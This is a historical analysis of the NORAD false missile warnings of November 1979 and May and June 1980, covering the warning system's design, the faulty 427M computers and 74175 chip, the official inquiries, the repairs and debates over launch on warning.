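# The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as warnings about automated nuclear systems

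## How the United States watched for missile attack in 1979

On 9 November 1979, and again in May and June 1980, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) sent American command posts false warnings of a Soviet missile attack. Simulated attack data that had entered the live system caused the November warning, and a failed 46-cent chip caused the later ones. Officers recognized each warning as false within minutes, but people still cite the incidents in debates about how far to trust computers, and lately artificial intelligence, to warn of nuclear war.

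NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command, gathered and assessed missile warning data inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, under 1,200 feet of granite. A false warning is a sign of missile attack when none is under way. An alert is a step that military forces take in response to a warning, true or false, such as starting bomber engines.

### From rocket flame to display screen

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) is the fullest public account of the system. The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked the two senators to investigate the June incidents. Their report describes how the system would detect a Soviet attack that used land-based intercontinental missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched missiles (SLBMs) together. Infrared satellites would first detect the heat of the rocket motors, and the system would compare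 that heat signature with those it had recorded from Soviet missiles. Within minutes Pave Paws, a radar that watched the seas off the east and west coasts, would detect the SLBMs. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), with radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, would detect the ICBMs several minutes later. A radar called PARCS would detect them last, on their way down.

Computers in Cheyenne Mountain analysed the data and sent the results in messages to display screens at three other command posts. One was the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. The others were the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon and its alternate (ANMCC) at Fort Ritchie, Maryland.

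The satellites and Pave Paws also sent data directly to all four command posts, so an officer at SAC, the NMCC or the ANMCC could compare two displays of a submarine missile attack, one computed directly from the sensor data and one from NORAD. All other data, including that from BMEWS, reached those three posts only after NORAD's computers had processed it. If NORAD's computers showed submarine missiles, SAC could check the warning against both satellite and radar data it received directly, but for ICBMs it could check only the satellite data.

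The mix of satellites and radars followed a rule called dual phenomenology, under which two kinds of sensor that detect different physical effects should both confirm an attack. A satellite detects heat, and a radar detects an object in flight, so solar glare may fool a satellite but should not affect a radar. In a study summarised by the National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified records, analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas thought the chance of a false alarm from any one warning system was negligible, and the chance of matching false alarms from two different kinds "infinitesimal". The second estimate holds only if the two systems are independent. The sensors were more or less independent, but their data met in NORAD's computers, where an error could display missiles that neither satellite nor radar had detected. The direct feed was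 the protection against that kind of error.

Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, finds the rule still present after the Cold War, in a 2011 instruction of US Strategic Command. The instruction also acknowledges that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated".

### The time available, and launch on warning

An ICBM needed about 30 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States. According to Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), satellites would detect a launch within seconds, processed data would be ready within minutes, and BMEWS would detect the missile about halfway through its flight. Missiles launched from submarines could arrive much sooner. One warning system of the 1960s gave only three to seven minutes' notice of a launch off the North American coast, according to the National Security Archive's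 *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The same publication quotes Robert Gates, a White House aide in the 1970s and later secretary of defense, as saying that a president would also have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation, estimated in 1975 that Minuteman missiles, the bulk of the American ICBM force, would take about seven minutes after the president's decision to reach high altitude.

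These minutes mattered so much because of an option called launch on warning: firing missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate only after confirming that it has taken place. Launch on warning appealed to planners because Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten American silos, and missiles fired in time would leave the attacker hitting empty holes. Harold Brown, later President Carter's defense secretary, argued in 1970 that the mere capability would make a Soviet strike on the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. In office he supported putting a version of it, launch under attack, into the nuclear war plan. (The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically; other people drew a distinction, usually over how much confirmation came first.)

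By the autumn of 1979 the option was in the plan. Lieutenant Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted it removed, but his superiors kept it. Odom wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough" for Washington to know whether anyone was attacking its ICBMs. He also thought the targets made little sense, since the American missiles would be striking silos the Soviets had already emptied.

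Only Odom's first point bears on false warnings. A country that plans to ride out an attack learns that a warning was false when half an hour passes and nothing explodes. Launch on warning removes that check, because the order has to go out before the predicted impact, and no one can take it back. Under Eisenhower, analysts on the National Security Council's Planning Board had pointed out that a commander could recall bombers but not ballistic missiles, and they doubted that American doctrine would allow launching missiles solely on information from a warning system. Paul Nitze, a veteran official and no dove, called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in a time of intense crisis. Borning later made a fuller case against it.

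Launch was not automatic. The president could decline to launch, and a warning on a screen went through several steps before anyone called the White House.

### Three levels of conference call

When a sensor reading was ambiguous or threatening, officers at the command posts joined a conference call. There were three kinds of call, each bringing in more senior people than the last. Hart and Goldwater counted how often officers had held each kind.

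| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display, routine | Duty officers at the command posts | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile Display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers at the command posts | 78 | 69 |
| Threat Assessment | More senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 2 | 2 |
| Missile Attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 | 0 |

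Crews held about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and nearly twelve a day in the first half of 1980, an increase the senators do not explain. A large number was unavoidable because various things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat that resembles a rocket's, and making the satellites less sensitive to them would have risked missing a launch. Crews also called a conference when they moved or reconfigured a sensor in a way that might produce odd data. All 3,703 routine conferences had one of these two causes.

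NORAD spokesmen told the senators that faults in computers and communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year. That figure deserves little weight, since nobody had kept records of these faults before June 1980.

A Missile Display Conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat. If the commander thought they might, a Threat Assessment Conference followed. Its members tried to establish the nature of the threat and could order first steps to help forces survive, such as readying aircraft for take-off. The president was not on this call but would join the next level, a Missile Attack Conference. Under a White House notification table of February 1977, a NORAD assessment of "medium" or "high" moved the call straight to that level. The National Security Archive (2024) found from declassified records that nobody had convened a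 Missile Attack Conference for a real warning by October 1980, though Carter had joined a rehearsal in October 1977.

Threat Assessment Conferences had been called before the four of 1979 and 1980. Odom's *Daily Report Item* (1978) records one in June 1978 that lasted seven minutes, was caused by a computer mistake at the PARCS radar, and was the third that year. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), lists a fifth conference for 1979 and 1980, on 6 June 1980. The senators' count of four is probably right, because the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that same day, notes that officers had contained the incident below the level of a Threat Assessment Conference.

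Two of the four, those of 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, came from NORAD's computers. The other two began with real objects in the sky.

### A falling rocket and a Soviet exercise

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the National Military Command Center brought Odom into a Threat Assessment Conference. A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, one of three on the West Coast, had registered a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom's memorandum to Brzezinski that day, describes "a very chilling experience" as he listened to NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

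Odom added that the duty officer should technically have gone further and started a NUCFLASH call, a separate kind of conference for accidental or unexplained launches, which would have brought in Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held back because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. This was sensible, but the second reason depended on waiting to see whether anything landed, which is impossible under launch on warning. Odom told Brzezinski that he and the president could have been on the line at once, but with only uncertain data to go on.

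Two days later, according to Odom's *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979), investigators had still not determined what the radar had detected. A decaying Soviet space object was one possibility, but investigation had made it seem less probable, and the radar's software should have been able to tell such an object from a missile. A year later, Hart and Goldwater stated without qualification that it was a rocket body in low orbit, close to re-entry. They had more time to find out, and their answer is more likely, but they did not explain why the software had failed to tell the rocket body from a missile.

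The other case involved real missiles. On the evening of 14 March 1980, Washington time (Hart and Goldwater date it to the 15th), Soviet forces launched submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. Launches there were not unusual, but early in a missile's flight, its direction and trajectory are consistent with a range of possible impact points, which warning officers call a threat fan. One missile's fan included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the NMCC convened a Threat Assessment Conference at 9:32 p.m. and ended it five minutes later, after determining that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, on the Soviet Pacific coast.

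According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), SAC changed its readiness at 9:30, two minutes before the conference began, and the president's airborne command post started to roll as the conference opened. Odom thought the duty officers might have been able to avoid the conference but were prudent to call it. He wrote of two missiles and the senators reported four, but this difference does not affect the explanation of the cause.

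In both cases the sensors had detected something, and the mistake was about what it was or where it was going. A second sensor or a few more minutes of observation corrects that kind of mistake. When a computer error between the sensors and the screen causes the alarm, there is no object to observe, so someone has to notice that the screen shows missiles no sensor has reported.

### The 427M computers

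The computers that connected the sensors to the display screens belonged to a system called 427M, which was in poor shape. NORAD began planning it soon after the Cheyenne Mountain complex opened in 1966. GAO reported that by 1981 the system consisted of 84 computers running more than 10 million software instructions, in three segments. One segment handled all incoming and outgoing communications, and GAO considered it the most critical. Another processed and displayed missile warning data, and the third tracked satellites and other objects in space.

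In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs decided that NORAD would use the standard computers of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, a Pentagon programme to equip its commands with common hardware and software. NORAD wanted a large scientific computer for tracking objects in space instead, but its protests failed. The standard Honeywell machines dated from the mid-1960s and, as Borning notes, were designed mainly for batch processing, which means working through a queue of jobs. Missile warning requires a computer to respond to events as they arrive. Writing the extra, more complicated software needed to compensate cost nearly $3 million a year, close to a quarter of NORAD's software resources. The machines still lacked capacity, and NORAD postponed 49 specific missile warning requirements indefinitely.

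Management made things worse. Eight contractors worked on 427M under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. NORAD's commander asked three times, without success, for the programme office or its manager to move from Massachusetts to Colorado. The move came only in 1975, and control of most contracts stayed in Massachusetts. The system was due to reach initial operation in 1976, but in May 1981 this was not expected until November of that year. The Air Force's Inspector General put the cost overrun at $80 million to $100 million. He reviewed nine warning sensor and command centre programmes and classed two as failures: 427M and the FSS-7, the type of radar at Mount Hebo.

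Hart and Goldwater blamed the delays on federal purchasing rules, which required the military to buy missile warning computers the same way it bought payroll computers. GAO disagreed. It was reporting to Jack Brooks, the congressman the purchasing law was named after, so it may have had reason to avoid criticizing the law, but its month-by-month comparison is hard to dispute. Buying the 427M computers took 34 months, exactly the normal time. The delay came afterwards, in software and testing, which took 121 months instead of the normal 30.

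NORAD started using the system before that process was finished. Hart and Goldwater say it came on line in 1979, two years before GAO expected it to reach initial operation, so it was still unfinished when it was handling live warnings that autumn. In a November memorandum to Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Brown admitted that there were "still some bugs to be worked on". NORAD had seen one danger in this arrangement and asked for a separate computer to test new software. The request failed for lack of funds, and testing continued in Cheyenne Mountain on the system used to watch for missiles.

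## The false warnings of November 1979 and of May and June 1980

Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time on 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the warning display in Cheyenne Mountain. NORAD was still testing software on its live system at the time. The computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as they were designed to do with a real one.

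### Simulated missiles on a live screen

The test scenario looked like a real attack, as it was meant to. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) says that the screens showed an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and that it did not look like a local fault. In the memorandum that Odom forwarded on 21 November, Brown told Carter that the display included over 200 submarine-launched missiles. A headline in the National Security Archive's 2020 posting gives 1,400 missiles, which is compatible with Brown's figure if the rest were ICBMs. NORAD's staff saw nothing wrong with the display at first and began the procedures for a mass raid, while an officer at the NMCC called a Threat Assessment Conference.

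The satellites and radars were working normally, and contrary to the screen, the satellites showed no launches and the radars showed no submarine missiles. According to Brown, officers at SAC and the NMCC noticed anomalies within sixty seconds because they had data directly from the sensors, and NORAD's staff began to notice them after about a minute. The conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

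By then aircraft were taking off. The National Security Archive counts ten fighters, along with the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war. The plane left Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, without the president or the secretary of defense. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a briefing for NATO allies, attributed the fighters' launch to "an alert prior to that time". The Archive, following the political scientist Scott Sagan, reads this as a false claim that an earlier alert had launched them. But the telegram's previous sentence gives the six-minute finding, so the phrase more naturally means that the fighters left before officers had confirmed the data as false.

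The sources disagree about whether nuclear forces also went on alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated a nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered any nuclear force to a higher state of alert, and the State Department told the allies much the same. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says bomber and missile forces went "on full alert". Kimball may be confusing November 1979 with June 1980, when SAC started its bombers' engines and the *New York Times* reported that missile crews had gone to a higher state of alert. Brown also had little reason to hide a bomber alert, since he was writing secretly to the president and told him about the fighters and the command post.

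Hart and Goldwater found that, until after the June incidents, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of missile attack. In June, a screen showed two missiles and then quickly 200, and the officer sent the crews to their aircraft within about two minutes. This counts against Brown's account. If he is right, the crews were not sent to their aircraft in November, even though a display showed over 200 missiles, and he does not explain why.

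The accounts also conflict on what NORAD concluded. According to the headline of the Archive's 2020 posting, NORAD decided after eight minutes that an "Attack Was Underway". According to *November 9, 1979*, a short almanac entry from the Air Force Historical Foundation, NORAD took eight minutes to declare its confidence that no attack was under way. The wording is so similar that one of the two probably added or dropped a "no" by mistake. The almanac is carelessly written (it dates the 1983 film *WarGames* to 1980), but its version fits the other evidence. The conference had dismissed the warning by then, and NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" that it was false. Brown's six minutes may be the time to the conference's judgement, and the almanac's eight the time to NORAD's formal statement.

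Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the live computer by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. In its account, NORAD was testing the 427M computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". A review board similar to those that investigate air crashes spent four months investigating the cause and ran its last test on 14 February 1980. Lieutenant General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, then told the Air Force chief of staff that testing had not reproduced the failure of a device called the Message Generator Recorder. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

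There may well have been a tape, since the State Department's telegram mentions one. The dispute is over whether a person loaded the wrong one, and Hartinger's letter does not name anyone who did. This matters for prevention because a rule can stop people from loading the wrong tape, but engineers who cannot reproduce a failure cannot be sure they have removed its cause. Brown had told Carter in November that a ban on connecting the test computer without warning had already made a recurrence impossible.

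### Brezhnev's message

Pentagon officials also reassured reporters that they had viewed the alert sceptically and had not thought it urgent enough to notify top government or military leaders, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), a summary of a press report. This explanation made the incident look worse to Moscow.

On 13 November the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance an oral message for Carter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Vance (1979) passed on the text the same day, though some later documents date the visit to the 14th. Brezhnev called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger". He said that if nobody had told the president, the world could find itself "on the brink of a precipice" without American leaders knowing. Such errors had to be excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He also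 did not accept the computer as an excuse, since people had ultimately made the decisions.

Odom (1979), in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, told Brzezinski that the message was not serious. The Soviet news agency TASS had taken the same line as Brezhnev, and NATO was to decide in December on new nuclear missiles for Europe, so Odom saw "an opening shot in a propaganda campaign" and wanted a sharp reply. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, asked whether Washington would not also worry if it learned of a similar Soviet false alert and the scrambling of a dozen planes. In a memorandum of 16 November, Shulman wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about handling them disturbed him. He thought the draft reply "kindergarten stuff" and asked why it had to be "so gratuitously snotty". Odom and Shulman could both have been right, because the Soviet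 government had a propaganda use for the incident and it was still reasonable to ask who in Washington had known about it.

According to the Archive, Vance mistakenly approved the version Shulman disliked and then did not want to reopen the matter. A mid-level State Department official delivered it to the Soviet embassy on 4 December. It described Brezhnev's message as "inaccurate and unacceptable" and American forces as under "reliable control", but did not address his demand that there be no errors. The Soviets replied later that month that they had not meant to start a polemic and that their concern was "profound and natural". Dobrynin raised the subject again in June 1980, after the next alarms, and Vance's successor, Edmund Muskie, told him that human judgement kept false signals from creating a danger of war.

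### Thirty-three minutes on 3 June

The first of the 1980 failures came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and, at nearly the same time, the screen at Fort Ritchie showed 9,000. Brown gave Carter these figures on 7 June in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). Nobody took any alert action, and NORAD began a technical investigation.

Six days later, on 3 June, the false numbers lasted much longer. Pavel Podvig, a researcher on nuclear forces, reconstructed that night in a 2023 post on his blog, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, using Brown's report, Hart and Goldwater's report, and Budura's NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). The times below are in Eastern Daylight Time.

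| Time | What the screens showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds | SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch |
| 2:27 | | SAC sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | | NORAD reported all clear |
| 2:29 | SAC: screen clear | Crews shut down engines but stayed on board |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 ICBMs, apparently from the BMEWS radars | |
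| 2:37 | NMCC: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 2:39 | NMCC, soon afterwards: 220 ICBMs, all shown as having already hit | The NMCC called a Missile Display Conference |
| 2:40 | | NORAD assessed the data as false |
| 2:49 | | The NMCC called a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post took off |
| 2:54 | | NORAD formally answered "no" |
| 2:57 | | The conference ended |
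| 2:58 | | SAC ended its alert |

NORAD denied the attack four times and was right each time. Its officers never saw the false numbers, because their own screen received its data by a different route. NORAD also had no display of the messages it was sending out, so its officers could not see what was worrying SAC. In November, by contrast, the simulated attack had appeared on NORAD's own screen.

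Officers at the other posts had good reasons to doubt the warning, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow a pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different missiles. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that the right people had recognised the indication as false within two or three minutes. SAC ordered bomber crews to start their engines at about the same time. It acted on warnings it knew to be ambiguous because bombers that waited for certainty might not have got off the ground.

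The Threat Assessment Conference is harder to explain, because the NMCC called it nine minutes after NORAD had assessed the data as false. Hart and Goldwater say the duty officer wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this "way too generous" and asks why the officers could not have ended it much earlier. The conference also prompted Pacific Command to launch its airborne command post, Blue Eagle, which stayed in the air for several hours.

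The president's airborne command post taxied into position at Andrews and stopped there. Podvig places the order to hold at about 2:29, when SAC's screen cleared. But according to the White House fact sheet that Carter saw on 5 June, the watch officer gave the order after the submarine missiles had disappeared from the NMCC's screen, which did not show any until 2:37. The order probably came later than Podvig thinks.

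Borning says the incident lasted three minutes and 12 seconds, about a tenth of Podvig's figure. That is close to the time SAC took to clear its screen and shut down its engines, so Borning may have timed only the first part of the incident.

### Zeros and twos

Carter asked on 3 June what had triggered the display. Brzezinski (1980) replied the next day, in *Missile Warning Incident*, that the Pentagon did not yet know. NORAD set up its computers as they had been on 3 June to try to reproduce the error, which recurred on the afternoon of 6 June.

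SAC's screen showed 2,000 ICBMs. A few seconds later the NMCC's screen showed 6 missiles and Fort Ritchie's showed 2,020. Within two minutes SAC again had crews start their engines, but a White House memorandum of that day records that the president's command post did not move this time. NORAD said it had no confidence in the displays and gave its formal "no" after three and a half minutes. The NMCC closed its Missile Display Conference half a minute later. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after the first display.

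The software check that NORAD installed after 3 June to catch a repeat failed to stop this one. By then the command posts also had a permanent telephone link so that people could override false computer data, but SAC still started its aircraft engines. Either nobody had warned SAC that NORAD was trying to reproduce the error, or the warning made no difference. Brown's report to Carter, written the next day, does not mention the attempt. Podvig leaves open whether the attempt caused the recurrence or the fault happened again on its own.

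Investigators traced the error to a communications multiplexer, a small computer that put the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other command posts. To test the lines, it continuously sent a filler message in the same form as a real attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 74175 chip was changing some of the zeros to twos. If the space for submarine missiles held 000, changing the last digit would show 002, or two missiles, and changing the first would show 200. SAC's display went from 2 to 200 in 18 seconds. Two changed digits would give 220, or 2,020 in a four-digit space. The fault affected different posts and parts of the message at random, so the screens disagreed.

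A 74175 stores four binary digits. If the multiplexer coded decimal digits in the ordinary way, 0 was 0000 and 2 was 0010, so one bit stuck at 1 would turn every zero into a two. As Podvig points out, random twos do not account for the 6 missiles displayed at the NMCC on 6 June or the 9,000 at Fort Ritchie on 28 May. A 6 is 0110, which requires a second wrong bit, and a 9 is 1001, which requires two different bits to be wrong and the bit that produces a two to be correct. Brown listed both numbers in the same report in which he blamed random twos for all three incidents.

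No one established why the chip had failed, either. Ford Aerospace, working with NORAD's engineers, concluded that the chip caused the June events, but several laboratories examined the tarnish on its pins and ruled that out as the reason for the failure. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD engineers had tested the suspect chip and could not make it fail again, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. The chip could still have been the cause, since intermittent faults are often hard to reproduce. The false display did recur on 6 June, but that was before investigators had singled out any circuit. After both the November and June events, investigators could identify the device that had failed but could not make it fail again.

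### The telephone call at three in the morning

The best-known scene from these incidents comes from Robert Gates's 1996 memoir, which the National Security Archive quotes. As Gates remembered Brzezinski telling it, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski said he would wait for confirmation before calling the president, and told Odom to make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

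Gates blamed an exercise tape, which would put the call in November 1979, and the Archive gave it that date in 2012. The hour does not fit, because the November warning came when Brzezinski would normally have been up and at work. UPI (2019) puts the November warning at 3 a.m., perhaps taking the time from this story. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980, which fits better. The first false missiles appeared at 2:25 that night, and SAC's crews really were starting engines. The numbers are also close, since SAC's screen showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, a total of 2,220. Brzezinski or Gates could easily have attached the exercise tape, the more famous cause, to the wrong night.

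Even so, the story is hard to fit into the June timetable. A headline in the Archive's 2020 posting quotes Odom on the conference of 3 June, "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". If he learned of the warning from the conference, he did so at 2:49 at the earliest, and the conference ended at 2:57. He would have had to call Brzezinski three times in those eight minutes, and to report 2,200 missiles after NORAD had already assessed the data as false. If he wrote that line to Brzezinski, it was also an odd thing to tell him after waking him with one call and making two more. After the four o'clock conference of 3 October 1979, Odom had informed Brzezinski by memorandum.

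So 3 June 1980 is the likelier date, but Odom's line confirms only that he was listening that night, and the rest depends on Gates's memory of what Brzezinski told him. The date also affects how we read the exchange with Moscow. In 2012 the Archive considered the press report that no top official had been told of the November warning misleading, because it believed Odom had phoned Brzezinski that day. If he phoned in June instead, that reason no longer holds, and what Brezhnev complained about may have been true.

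## The official inquiries and the first critics, 1979 to 1993

In the memorandum that Odom forwarded on 21 November 1979, Harold Brown told Carter that the November warning was a "freak incident", that the warning system was "fundamentally sound", and that the error could not happen again. He wrote that the key point was that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way".

The false alarms of June 1980 changed Brown's mind about the machines. In a U.S. Department of Defense memorandum of 7 June, he called the situation "very serious" and worried that after several false alarms people might ignore a real one. By 12 July, according to the National Security Archive, he was warning Carter that "another, unrelated malfunction may someday generate another false alert".

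Brown still trusted the people involved. On 13 June he suggested that the administration tell reporters that human safeguards would catch all false alerts "no matter how they are generated", and that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. Staff had caught only four false displays in seven months, one of which had lasted six seconds and none of which had come during a military confrontation with Moscow. That record alone was weak evidence, since a fair coin lands heads four times in a row once in sixteen attempts. Officers could also check NORAD's numbers against the sensors, which gave Brown better grounds for confidence, but only enough to say that such an action was very unlikely.

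In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a memorandum of June 1980, Odom urged Brzezinski to set up an outside commission at once, because the Joint Chiefs and SAC "cannot be left to review the problems alone". He suggested James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, as its head, partly because the job would keep Schlesinger from criticising Carter in public that summer. Brown had already organised a task force of computer experts, and Brzezinski had told Carter that William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, would lead a wider review. Both of these reviews were run from within the Pentagon, and the outside reviews came from Congress.

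### Two inquiries from Congress

In October 1980, Hart and Goldwater credited three clues with exposing the false data of 3 June. Two of them, the senseless numbers and the disagreement between command posts, existed only because the fault was so crude. The chip scattered twos at random, which produced an attack that nobody would plan. The simulated attack of November 1979 was realistic and appeared at several posts at once, so officers had to rely mainly on the sensors.

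The senators were more concerned about what happened next on 3 June. After the officers had decided that the data were wrong, there was "an air of confusion", and the senators asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack had one followed. Officers under extreme pressure need procedures prepared in advance, but no checklist can cover every sequence of events, and the senators were not sure that training taught controllers the right balance between following the list and using their own judgement. They left both questions open. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory was still studying how people and machines worked together in the 427M system.

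Even so, their main conclusion was that the June incidents had "in no way" brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people evaluated the data at every step and many decisions lie between starting a bomber's engines and sending it to attack. The evidence supports them. NORAD maintained throughout that there was no attack, and nobody convened the conference that would have included the president.

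Hart and Goldwater also found that four Air Force commands shared the management of missile warning. They wanted one commander in charge of its resources, but they advised against letting the same command judge whether an attack was under way and respond to it. That separation had helped on 3 June, when SAC was starting engines to save its bombers while NORAD, which had no bombers to protect, kept reporting that it saw no launches.

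GAO was harsher in May 1981, calling the November and June failures preventable and attributing them to procedural errors and too few software checks on outgoing messages. Jack Brooks had requested the audit because he thought the Senate report blamed federal computer purchasing for the false warnings. GAO found no such link, and the senators had not claimed one, since they blamed the chip for the June warnings.

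GAO also wrote that the warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Four years later its head, Charles Bowsher, told a House subcommittee that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Neither the audit nor Bowsher's testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), offers evidence for this beyond the alerts themselves. Bowsher had a point if he meant bombers taking off, since the crews had their engines running, but nothing in the record suggests that anyone was about to launch a missile.

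### The repairs

NORAD and SAC made changes to block each of the failures that the inquiries had identified.

| What had gone wrong | Repair |
|---|---|
| NORAD tested software on the computers that were watching for missiles. | A $16 million test centre in Colorado Springs, physically and electrically separate from Cheyenne Mountain |
| The filler message had the form of an attack message, so one wrong digit showed missiles. | A new filler message that reported only the state of the line |
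| No program compared an outgoing message with the data behind it. | Programs that traced each message through every stage of its preparation |
| NORAD's officers could not see what their computers were sending. | A display of outgoing messages, and an alarm whenever one reported missiles |
| The other posts could not tell that a digit had changed on the way. | A cyclic redundancy check, a number computed from the message and sent with it |
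| SAC's duty officer had to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. | An instruction to compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data first, under most conditions |

The test centre was the separate computer that NORAD had failed to get before November 1979. According to Hart and Goldwater, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months now took less than two, and the centre began work in September 1980.

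The new filler message used to test the line had no space for missile numbers, so a damaged one could not report 200 missiles. This was probably the best of the repairs to the June fault, because it did not depend on anyone noticing an error.

The redundancy check was standard practice elsewhere, and Borning called its absence "a grave oversight". The sender treats the message as a long binary number, divides it by a number that both ends know, and attaches the remainder. The receiver does the same division and rejects the message if the remainders differ. The division uses a special arithmetic in which nothing carries from one column to the next. Suppose the message is the single digit 0, coded as 0000, and the divisor is 1011. The sender adds three zeros to make room for the remainder, divides, gets a remainder of 000, and sends 0000 000. If a faulty chip then turns the digit into a 2,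 coded as 0010, the receiver gets a remainder of 110, which does not match the 000 in the message. The receiver therefore rejects the message, and no missiles appear on the screen.

But if the chip changes the digit before the sender does the division, the sender gets 110 and transmits 0010 110. The receiver finds a match and displays two missiles. The check catches only errors that happen after the sender computes it, so engineers have to compute it before the data reaches any part that might fail. The check would not have helped in November 1979, when the simulated attack was already in the computers and they transmitted it unchanged. Message tracing has the same limit, since it confirms only that the output matches the input.

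SAC's new instruction also covered false input. On 13 June Brown had told Carter that bombers on the ground must go to a higher alert on any missile warning, however unlikely, because they no longer flew on constant airborne alert. NORAD's July talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, records a different rule, that SAC would keep its current posture until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or SAC received data directly from the sensors. The bombers might lose a little time in a real attack, but a fault in NORAD's computers would no longer be enough to make them start their engines.

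Comparing displays works well only if different computers agree about real data, and in 1985 they often did not. Bowsher testified that NORAD's computers and those at the other three posts could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised this problem in 1980 but had only half resolved it. Disagreement between screens had helped expose the false warning of 3 June 1980, but it could also lead officers to doubt a true one. Bowsher also said that false events "have not stopped". Until a new power supply came into service in November 1985, a power cut could still shut down Cheyenne Mountain's computers for five or six minutes, about a fifth of an ICBM's flight time. The Pentagon had promised replacement computers by 1987 but now expected them in 1992 at the earliest.

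### Borning's argument against launch on warning

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the senators about the 1980 false alarms. He wrote in 1987 that the United States had been "nowhere near" launching its missiles, because the procedures relied on human judgement and gave people enough time to notice that a computer was wrong. He also thought simultaneous false alarms from independent sensors were very unlikely in normal circumstances, though most of his paper is about abnormal circumstances.

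It starts from the premise that programmers can sometimes prove that a program does what its specification requires, but cannot prove that the specification covers everything that will happen. On 5 October 1960 a BMEWS radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and NORAD's system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Nobody had thought of the moon when writing the specification, so a program that met it would have made the same mistake.

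Routine use exposes an error like that quickly because the moon rises regularly. This is why Borning thinks people should trust a complex system only after long use under real conditions. For nuclear command, the most important conditions are a severe crisis with both sides on high alert, which no one can safely create for practice.

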